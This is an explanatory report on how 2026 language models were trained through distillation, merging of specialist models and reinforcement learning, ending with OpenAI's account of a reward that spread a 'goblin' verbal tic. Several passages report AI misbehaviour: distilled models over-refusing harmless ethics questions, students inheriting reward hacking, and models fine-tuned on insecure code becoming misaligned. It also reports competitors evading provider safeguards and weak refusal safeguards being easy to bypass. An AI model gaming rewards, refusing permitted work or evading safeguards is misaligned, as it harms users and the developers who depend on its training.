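The latent ability may itself have come partly from other models, in which case some distillation took place before any distillation experiment. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5's initial training included question-and-answer text. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's base model was trained on a large amount of reasoning text, and that this helped it produce plausible attempts for RL to select from.

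The s1 result is a problem for a company that wants to protect its lead, because a small team can collect 1,000 solutions quickly, and requesting that many looks much like ordinary use.

### What students fail to inherit

Most of these results are for mathematics and code, and a student can match its teacher there but differ elsewhere. The position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticises the common assumption that a student with the teacher's score on the main test has kept the relevant ability. It cites earlier findings that distillation can weaken calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness and the ability to tell which requests to accept or refuse.

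*Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that distilled models generalise less well than their teachers. A student model may work out that 5 − 2 = 3 but get the reverse problem, 3 + 2, wrong. One would expect this if the student had learned the form of particular solutions better than the relation between the numbers.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave more stereotyped answers (10.5%, compared with 4.9%) and more toxic ones (20.3%, compared with 17.7%). They refused too many harmless ethics questions but declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, when declining would often have been wise. They did better on privacy. Because the baseline is not the teacher model, these figures can't show which faults the student copied and which it acquired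 through fine-tuning.

Some of a teacher model's faults clearly carry over to its student. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a teacher fine-tuned on one task without restrictions gave its student the highest score on that task, but the student's results on other tests fell severely. The teacher had overfitted in the same way. A teacher fine-tuned with more restrictions gave its student a smaller gain, about 13 points, and left the student's other abilities mostly intact. In the same experiments, an 8-billion-parameter specialist taught an 8-billion-parameter student better than a 14-billion-parameter teacher did.

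A stronger teacher may also write solutions that a particular student can't use. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing for this by showing the student the first part of a correct solution, letting it finish several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. If it rarely does, the solution may be a poor training example for that student even though every step is right. Students can also pick up less visible traits, including habits that the examples never mention, as OpenAI's case of the goblins shows.

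### From training on one's own models to copying a rival's

DeepSeek owned both R1 and V3 and published what it did. When the teacher model belongs to a competitor, the student model's developer has good reason not to disclose the training, because leading companies' terms generally forbid customers from using model outputs to train competing models.

In January 2025, shortly after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, but it did not publish its evidence. In the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says that the initial training data for V3's base model came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also says that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from those models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

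Even if DeepSeek copied from OpenAI's models, as OpenAI claimed, that would not fully explain R1's success. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, and DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's large gains to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. But text from OpenAI's models could still have improved the base model enough for that training to work.

Anthropic made a more specific accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic calls distillation itself legitimate and notes that companies routinely distil their own models. It objects to competitors using hidden accounts to gain abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them.

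In a later threat report, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger figures. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It counted over 12 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

These numbers are large compared with the 800,000 examples DeepSeek needed for its distilled models. But an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers. It also says Alibaba used Claude to help build training infrastructure. Both uses would add to the totals whether or not the companies trained on the answers.

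According to Infobae, Anthropic says Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Versions of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 were already public by early April 2026, so exchanges from May onwards can't have contributed to those first versions. Alibaba may have collected data earlier or used the later data for updates, but the published totals don't show whether it did either.

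In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the companies' accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek has run organised distillation campaigns since at least 2024 to train R1 and V3. They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it has significantly shortened their development times.

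On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that The Information's report rests largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has published logs or training data to support it.

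| Claim | Made by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| V3 trained on material derived from R1 | DeepSeek | Its own technical report on both models' training |
| V3's base model saw answers by OpenAI's models | DeepSeek | Its own account, with no exact amount |
| Three companies made over 16 million exchanges with Claude | Anthropic | Its account data, which outsiders can't check |
| Alibaba trained Qwen models on Claude's reasoning | Anthropic | Allegation about another company's training |
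| DeepSeek distilled US models for R1 and V3 | NSA, CISA and FBI | Allegation by government agencies |
| New Kimi and DeepSeek models relied on GPT-6 Astra | The Information | Mostly anonymous sources |

Anthropic is well placed to know who used Claude and what they asked for, but it cannot directly observe a competitor's training runs. The accused companies have said little publicly. IBTimes UK reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

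Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That seems likely, because a developer who wants another model's skills has little reason to collect its refusals. Anthropic's example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which a US government centre rated the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber operations and whose safeguards Anthropic found easy to bypass, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. The weak safeguards don't by themselves show that GLM-5.3 was distilled, since a developer can also neglect safeguards in a model it trained independently.

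Anthropic announced better defences on 12 October, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that they have cut the data taken by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to CNN Chile, the company expects it and the distillers to keep adapting to each other, and has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new measures. The reduction applies only to Claude, and IBTimes UK cites sources who said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI's models.

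### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most of the accused companies release open-weight models, so distillation matters when interpreting the capability gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The estimate is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

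For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap for that day is the time since that date, and Epoch's estimate is the average of the daily gaps. To test significance, Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations.

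Epoch's test is generous because a model can count as having caught up even if its score is lower. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. Under Epoch's rule, Kimi K2.6 would count as level with Gemini 3 Pro if it scored higher in one recalculation out of twenty. If catching up required a higher score, Kimi K2.6 would have been at least five months behind at release, and the average gap would rise from four months to six.

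Epoch gives two other reasons the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores. Companies with closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased, as OpenAI has done with its mathematics model, and the index can't include those.

Distillation may also make the gap in scores much smaller than the gap in methods. A developer that trains on a competitor's answers needs time to collect them and fine-tune a model, but it can skip some of the research that made the answers possible. Four months would then measure how quickly it can follow a leader, and it might need far longer without one. The effect can be large. In DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment, the same base model scored about 26 points higher on the AIME after training on R1's solutions than after RL applied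 directly to it.

The gap's history gives this objection less support. Epoch AI earlier found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, a period that began well before the campaigns the US agencies describe. The gap widened slightly as distillation grew, from about seven index points to eight, but it should have narrowed if distillation were the main thing keeping open-weight models close. Distillation may still have prevented the gap from widening further, particularly if closed models were improving faster.

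The companies behind these models have also developed their own RL algorithms, including GRPO, GSPO and CISPO. Chinese developers may therefore lag in computing power or training data without being far behind in their knowledge of algorithms.

Anthropic's new defences offer a partial test of the objection. If distillation has kept the gap small and the 90 to 99% reduction lasts, open-weight models released in 2027 should fall further behind. But if their developers have switched to distilling another company's model, the gap could stay at four months even if the objection is right.

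## Merging separately trained specialists by on-policy distillation

Developers also distil their own models to merge specialists they have trained by RL in separate domains. In January 2026, Xiaomi gave one such method the name multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). By June, DeepSeek and NVIDIA were using it for their largest models.

### Why one RL run is not enough

RL on one kind of task often makes a model worse at another, because all tasks change the same parameters. According to a blog post by Xu (2026), RL on mathematics can shorten a model's reasoning and hurt its open-ended writing, RLHF can make it follow instructions less strictly, and RL on tool use can lower its scores in science and mathematics.

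Developers can mix all the tasks in one run, but then each task gets little training per step. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on NVIDIA's flagship open-weight model, describes batches of 8,192 rollouts, with 16 per prompt, which makes 512 prompts per batch. NVIDIA lists about 15 areas it wanted to improve, so an even split would give each area about 34 prompts per step.

Training on one task after another has a different problem, because later stages can undo earlier ones. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering. The final model achieved 98% of a specialist's gain in instruction following but only 57% in mathematics, where its scores had fallen during the software engineering stage.

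### One student, several teachers

MOPD starts from a single model that has gone through SFT. The developer copies it and uses RL, usually GRPO, to train each copy on one domain. Each copy can have its own rewards and settings, and different teams can train the copies at the same time.

The developer then freezes these specialists and goes back to the starting model, which becomes the student. The student receives prompts from all the domains and writes its own rollouts. The training system sends each rollout to the specialist for that domain, so the coding specialist would score an attempted bug fix. The specialist calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point, without writing an answer of its own. Training then makes a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the specialist gave it a lower one.

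On-policy distillation gives the student feedback on its own mistakes. A student fine-tuned on a teacher's text is trained only on situations that the teacher gets into, so it has no practice at recovering from an early mistake that the teacher would never make.

The feedback is also much more detailed than in ordinary RL, which usually gives a whole rollout one score. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) includes a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it only as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began this wrong line of reasoning, so those tokens were penalized. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it was predictable from what the student had already written.

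### Reverse KL divergence with two tokens

Suppose the student has written "The ice in the hot pan will" and can continue only with "melt" or "stay":

| | "melt" | "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Signal if the student writes this token | +0.41 | −1.39 |

The signal is log(π_T/π_S), the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. It replaces the advantage in the policy gradient. Its average over the student's own choices, with the sign reversed, is the reverse KL divergence:

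D(π_S ‖ π_T) = Σᵥ π_S(v) · log[π_S(v) / π_T(v)]

The sum runs over the possible next tokens v. For the example it gives 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. RLHF uses the same measure to penalise drift from the starting model, but here a specialist replaces the starting model. Thinking Machines Lab could therefore add the method to existing RL software by changing one line.

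Both signals push the student towards "melt". In a one-parameter model like the one for the primes problem, an average step of size 1 would raise the probability of "melt" from 60% to about 70%. When the probability reaches 90%, the student matches the teacher and both signals are zero.

Unlike GRPO, on-policy distillation doesn't need a group of rollouts with different scores. One rollout is enough, even if its answer is wrong, and NVIDIA found no benefit from using more than one per prompt.

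The signal from a single token is noisy. In the example, it varies between +0.41 and −1.39, although the average is −0.31. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this noise often makes training unstable. DeepSeek therefore compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens, at every position. Storing these probabilities would take too much memory, so DeepSeek saves the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recalculates the probabilities from it when needed.

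Other developers compare the teacher and student on only the most likely tokens. Ma and colleagues tried this with 64 tokens and got slightly worse results than with single tokens. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes the opposite result for a 0.8-billion-parameter model that reads documents. Its developers suspect that such a small student learns more easily when it sees how the teacher ranks several candidates.

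Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it does little for tokens that the student almost never writes. If the student gave "melt" a probability of one in a million, its rollouts would hardly ever contain the word, and the teacher could hardly ever reward it. Forward KL weights tokens by the teacher's probability instead and gives about 0.23 in the example. SFT on a teacher's text minimises forward KL, which is one reason to do some SFT before on-policy distillation.

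The choice between forward and reverse KL also affects any RL that follows. In one experiment in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), a student trained with reverse KL solved about 45% of MATH-500 problems, but its score fell to about 36% during later GRPO training. A student trained with forward KL started at about 40% and rose to 45%. Reverse KL had left the first student with less varied answers, so RL had fewer alternatives to explore. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes merging four specialists into a model for engineering tasks, using forward KL on the student's own rollouts.

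### From the 2023 papers to released models

Two papers in June 2023 described on-policy distillation from a single teacher for language models. Gu and colleagues called their version MiniLLM, and Agarwal and colleagues called theirs generalised knowledge distillation (GKD). Google's Gemma 2, from June 2024, appears to be the first released model documented to use the approach, which would make the lag from publication to release about 12 months.

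Alibaba used it for the smaller Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, and compared it with RL in the report it published that May. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the results for an 8-billion-parameter model that had first gone through SFT on a teacher's answers:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| SFT, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
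| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores with about a tenth of the GPU hours, though that figure presumably excludes the compute used to train the teacher, as DeepSeek's comparison for R1 did.

Thinking Machines Lab then tried to replicate the result. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with written-out solutions gave 60% on the AIME, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The lab estimates that the distillation took 9 to 30 times less computation than reaching 70% by more SFT, depending on whether one counts the computation used to produce the SFT examples. It extrapolated from a trend that SFT would need about 2 million prompts, and didn't run the longer SFT. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's finished version of the same base model, because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.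 So the replication mainly shows that a model can quickly catch up with a better-trained version of itself.

MOPD does something close to this with several teachers. Xiaomi coined the name for MiMo-V2-Flash, which it released in December 2025, 30 months after the first papers on on-policy distillation. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) followed in January, and Ma and colleagues published a paper dedicated to MOPD on 29 June. The publication lag for the multi-teacher version is therefore negative, because the model came out shortly before the technical report and about six months before the dedicated paper.

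Other developers' models followed between February and June. Some of these companies were probably already working on the idea rather than imitating Xiaomi. *DeepSeek-V4* introduces the method with citations to MiniLLM and Thinking Machines Lab's post, not to Xiaomi's report. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, three months after Xiaomi's report and six months after the post.

The 30-month gap probably reflects a lack of need more than a lack of awareness. Lambert and Timbers point out that RL had become expensive and its tasks had started to conflict, while training a specialist had become routine. Few developers in 2023 had a set of strong RL specialists to merge. RLHF was similarly delayed until language models were good enough to train with it.

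### How the 2026 models use it

Most of the new models merge domains, but GLM-5 and Composer 2.5 use on-policy distillation for other purposes:

| Model | Date | Teachers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | December 2025 | Specialists, and sometimes the student itself | Merge domains |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Versions saved after earlier training stages | Recover lost skills |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialists | Merge domains, replacing mixed RL |
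| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | More than ten specialists, in two rounds | Merge domains after mixed RL |
| Composer 2.5 | by July 2026 | The same model with a hint | Teach a particular behaviour |

Xiaomi trained specialists for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. By default, it adds the teacher's signal to an ordinary RL advantage:

A = log(π_T/π_S) + α · A_RL

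Here α sets the weight of the RL part, so the student can learn from a teacher and from checked answers at the same time. This gives it a way to surpass the teacher.

Z.ai trained GLM-5 first on reasoning, then on work as an agent, then on general abilities. According to *GLM-5* (2026), skills from earlier stages can gradually deteriorate during later ones. Z.ai therefore added a final distillation stage, in which versions of the model saved after earlier stages act as teachers. For example, if the model got worse at mathematics while learning to work as an agent, the version saved after reasoning RL can teach it that skill again. The prompts come from each teacher's RL training set.

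DeepSeek had already used specialists for V3.2 in December 2025. It trained six, fine-tuned one model on text they generated, and then gave that model a single GRPO run on mixed tasks. For V4, it replaced the mixed run entirely with on-policy distillation. V4's specialists differ in subject and in how long they reason. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for the model's three levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for long answers.

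NVIDIA kept the mixed RL run and added distillation after it. The teachers covered areas such as software engineering, web search, office work, and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents. NVIDIA then trained more teachers from the improved student and ran a second round of distillation. In areas with no specialist, the student as it was before the first round served as the teacher.

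NVIDIA fine-tuned one of these specialists, the teacher for science, mathematics and coding, largely on solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some of what DeepSeek's model had learned by RL could therefore pass into NVIDIA's specialist by SFT, and from there into Nemotron 3 Ultra by on-policy distillation.

Cursor's Composer 2.5 serves as its own teacher. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Cursor adds a hint about the desired behaviour to the model's input and uses the hinted model to score text written without the hint. The hint might be a reminder to run the tests before finishing. The unhinted model gradually learns to behave as if it had received the hint. Hugging Face also notes that the specialists used for merging are usually the same size as the student. They can teach it because they have had more training in one domain.

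The method has continued to spread. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that use the method. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two NVIDIA models released together, of which only Super had an MOPD stage.

### Comparing MOPD with other ways to merge

The most direct comparison comes from Ma and colleagues. They started with the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model each time and tried to give it skills in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They converted the results to a scale on which 0 is the starting model and 1 is the specialist in each domain. On a test of software repairs, for instance, the starting model scored 35.8 and the specialist 51.2. MOPD reached 50.4, so it gets (50.4 − 35.8)/(51.2 − 35.8), or 0.95. The averages over the three domains were:

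| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.937 |
| RL on all domains mixed together | 0.882 |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 0.857 |
| SFT on the specialists' rollouts | 0.824 |
| RL on one domain after another | 0.775 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.328 |

MOPD had the best average and the most even results across domains, but it came first on only two of the five tests. Mixed RL beat it on the 2025 AIME, and SFT on the specialists' rollouts beat it on that exam and on one test of instruction following. On software repairs, MOPD led mixed RL by 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500. Ma and colleagues give no error bars, so it isn't clear whether repeating the experiment would produce the same ranking.

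They also report that MOPD needed far fewer rollouts. It reached its teacher's level after about 25,000 rollouts for instruction following and 30,000 for software engineering, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain to come close. But each specialist had already trained on 150,000 to 175,000 rollouts, and with those included, MOPD used at least as many as mixed RL. MOPD therefore saves rollouts only if the developer already has the specialists or wants them for another reason.

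In a second round, Ma and colleagues trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from the merged model and distilled them into it, which raised the average from 0.937 to 0.986.

### When the method fails

A stronger teacher can make the student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and better model, as the teacher. The student then scored 51.6% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 54.5% before any distillation and 65.3% with the weaker specialist. When they compared the models on the 64 most likely tokens instead of only the one the student wrote, training collapsed and the student solved less than 1% of the problems.

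The large model reasoned too differently from the student. At the start of training, the per-token divergence between them was about 0.19, compared with 0.04 between the specialist and the student. The student kept writing things that the large model would rarely write, so it received mostly penalties and little guidance on what to do instead.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found the same sensitivity with teachers of about equal ability. They trained two copies of a small base model, each with a different 4-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. The model learned more from the teacher whose likely next tokens overlapped more with its own. Later in training, the overlap was similar for both students, but the gap in their scores remained.

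The teacher also needs to have learned something new to the student. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through RL and distilled it from its own pre-RL version, and it lost almost all of its gains. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, trained on similar data, scored slightly higher than the student, yet distilling from it reduced the student to the same level. Benchmark scores are thus a poor guide to choosing a teacher, and an earlier saved version of the student may be a risky choice if it lacks skills the student has since gained. Z.ai limits this risk in GLM-5 by taking each teacher's prompts from the tasks that teacher was trained on.

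NVIDIA encountered the mismatch when its teams trained the student and the teachers in parallel on different SFT data, and merging them directly gave poor results. NVIDIA then added a short round of SFT on examples from the teachers' training data before distillation, which Li and colleagues also recommend. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another remedy, Δ-MOPD, which transfers only what changed in the teacher during training. For example, if training raised the teacher's raw score for a token by 2, the student's target is its own starting score plus 2.

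Li and colleagues found that the teacher's signal becomes less reliable later in a rollout, and that instability starts in those late tokens and spreads back to earlier ones. This could be a serious problem for agents, which may write tens of thousands of tokens during a task. However, NVIDIA allowed rollouts of up to 192,000 tokens when it merged its specialists, so long rollouts alone don't rule out the method.

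A student can also match its teachers on familiar tasks while getting worse at others. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 students on sets of mathematics problems. The students reached 96 to 103% of their teachers' scores on tests similar to the training problems, but scored 2 to 16% below the model they had started from on harder competition problems.

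Part of this result follows from how the researchers sorted the tests, counting one as familiar only if all three RL specialists stayed above 97% of the starting model's score. On every other test, at least one teacher had got worse, so a student that imitated its teachers closely would probably get worse too. But the loss was still about 4% when the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which was generally better than the student on the harder tests as well. The loss disappeared in experiments that combined a more capable teacher with broader training data. A company that distils on a wide range of prompts may therefore see a much smaller loss.

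Skills that a student learns separately may not work together. Wang and colleagues taught one model to code and to handle long documents. It improved on tests of each skill, but on coding problems with long inputs it stayed at about its original level, below both teachers. The usual way of choosing teachers may contribute. *MOPD-Router* notes that most systems pick a teacher by the prompt's domain label, so a task that needs two specialists gets only one.

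Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" because the student can score well only by doing what the teacher would probably do. But as with other kinds of distillation, the student can still learn the teacher's faults, including any reward hacking that a specialist learned in its own RL.

### Is it better or just convenient?

Most of the evidence for MOPD at full scale comes from companies describing their own products. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain. Its own results are more mixed:

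| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The student got only about a third of the possible gain in web research, and its creative writing became worse. Ma and colleagues later published a table of results for the same model that covers only teachers trained by RL. This is a reasonable restriction, but it leaves out these two tests, which had the largest losses.

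A comparison with the teachers also can't show whether mixed RL would have done as well. That would take paired training runs like those missing for GRPO's refinements. DeepSeek claims that on-policy distillation largely avoids the losses that often come with mixed RL and merging parameters, but gives no scores for those alternatives alongside the claim. V4's improvement over V3.2 can't show whether distillation was better either, because DeepSeek also changed the model's architecture, size and initial training data.

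Wang and colleagues provide somewhat stronger support because they were looking for the method's weaknesses. Their MOPD students lost 11.2 points on the harder mathematics tests, while students trained by mixed RL lost 15.7. Both results come from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a few narrow datasets, so the difference in a full-size model could be much larger or smaller.

Many competitors have adopted MOPD even though merging more than ten large teachers is expensive, which is also evidence in its favour. But they may have chosen it partly because it makes the work easier to organise. Each team can improve its own specialist without waiting for the others, and a failed run has to be restarted in only one domain. A company could prefer MOPD for those reasons even if mixed RL produced equally good models.

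Some developers have trained models without MOPD. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, started with three RL specialists, which Microsoft merged by fine-tuning one model on their written reasoning. That model then had a final round of RL. Lambert and Timbers consider this closer to DeepSeek's recipe for R1 than to its recipe for V4. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose report doesn't mention MOPD, went from SFT to joint RL on text and images. If *MOPD-Router* is right about Kimi K3, Moonshot has since adopted MOPD, though a list of adopters doesn't show whether the company wanted better scores or an easier way to divide the work.

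## OpenAI's goblins and the inheritance of unwanted habits

From November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the cause was a faulty RL reward, and the habit probably spread in two ways. Behaviour that OpenAI had rewarded in one setting turned up in others, and text written by models with the habit then became training data. The evidence for the spread between settings is fairly good. OpenAI showed that spread through reused text was possible, but not how much it mattered.

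### More goblins with each release

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can become 2.75 times as common, as "goblin" did, and still be rare. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming.

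The increase after GPT-5.4, in March 2026, was larger, and this time OpenAI looked for the cause. Many of the mentions of goblins were in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's personalities. Selecting it added a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation) that asked for a playful, wise and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it.

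GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* reports that people using GPT-5.5 with OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, noticed it kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins.

### A reward that favoured creatures

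OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out immediately. It gave higher scores to the rollouts with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If the words had no effect on the reward, this figure would have been roughly 50%. The 76.2% doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

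Even a small difference in score can reinforce a habit. Suppose a model writes four equally good explanations of why bread rises. Three score 0.70, and the one with a little goblin in the yeast scores 0.80. The average is 0.725, so the goblin answer has an advantage of +0.075 and the others −0.025. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, these become +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if only the goblin answer had been correct. RL then makes every token of that answer more likely, including the sensible ones about yeast. Over thousands of different prompts, RL repeatedly reinforces "goblin", while the sensible words vary.

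OpenAI has not said which algorithm it used, so the strength of this effect in its training is unknown. The mistake resembles the cheerful nonsense in the RLHF example.

### From Nerdy responses to ordinary ones

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, it tracked how often creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions went from 1% to 3% of Nerdy samples, they might have gone from 0.01% to 0.03% of the others. One would expect this if training had raised a general tendency to mention creatures and the Nerdy prompt multiplied it.

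Other experiments make this kind of spread plausible. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that when it trained a model mostly on standard RL data, plus a small share that rewarded beneficial traits, the improvement extended well beyond that share. Harmful effects can spread too. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned.

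OpenAI's account of the goblins does not include a training run that removed only the Nerdy reward, so a different reward that applied in both settings could have contributed. The audit makes this less likely because the Nerdy reward stood out so clearly, but OpenAI did not publish the results for its other rewards.

### From model-written text to the next model

Reusing the model's outputs as training data could have spread the habit further. In OpenAI's description, training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, which then appears in more rollouts. Some of these rollouts are used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes the model still more likely to use the word. OpenAI adds that reusing rollouts as preference data could have a similar effect.

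A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

SFT alone would not normally make a habit grow, because a model that imitates its examples well will use a word about as often as the examples do. But developers usually select which rollouts to use as examples. If 10% of rollouts mention goblins and those rollouts are twice as likely to be selected, 18% of the examples will mention goblins. After a second round with the same preference, the share rises to 31%. Repeating this process could explain why the habit grew from release to release, if the selection favoured rollouts that mention creatures.

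OpenAI doesn't report whether it did, or how many of the examples contained creatures. It also doesn't describe training the same model with and without those examples, which would be the direct test. The increase in GPT-5.5 is not conclusive either, because that model began training before OpenAI found the cause. The model may itself have gone through RL with the faulty reward, or started from parameters that already had the habit. In either case, it could have mentioned goblins even if it learned nothing from the SFT examples.

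### Why GPT-5.5 missed the repair

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 and measures the rise in creature words |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 mentions creatures more often, and OpenAI retires the Nerdy personality |
| April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, which still has the habit |
| 29 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its explanation |

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, which immediately reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's responses because most of them came from that setting. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out examples with creature words. These changes could only help models that had not yet gone through the affected stages of training, and GPT-5.5 was already in training and only weeks from release.

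OpenAI's employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the model's prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it tells the model not to bring up goblins, pigeons or any other creature or animal unless they are clearly relevant. The public found out when OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub, where the instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*. The instruction doesn't change the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it for users who want the goblin references.

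About four months passed between the first measurement of the habit and the removal of the reward. Much of that delay was probably due to low priority, because the November check only measured the habit. The habit then reached at least one more release because the models' development overlapped. A company that trains its next model while still studying the last one will often find a fault too late for both. Cursor, with its five-hour updates to Composer, can correct a reward much faster.

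OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show whether the repair worked in later models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both had the habit, and OpenAI used them as sources of training data for GPT-6 Astra. If the filter missed examples, Astra could have inherited some of the habit.

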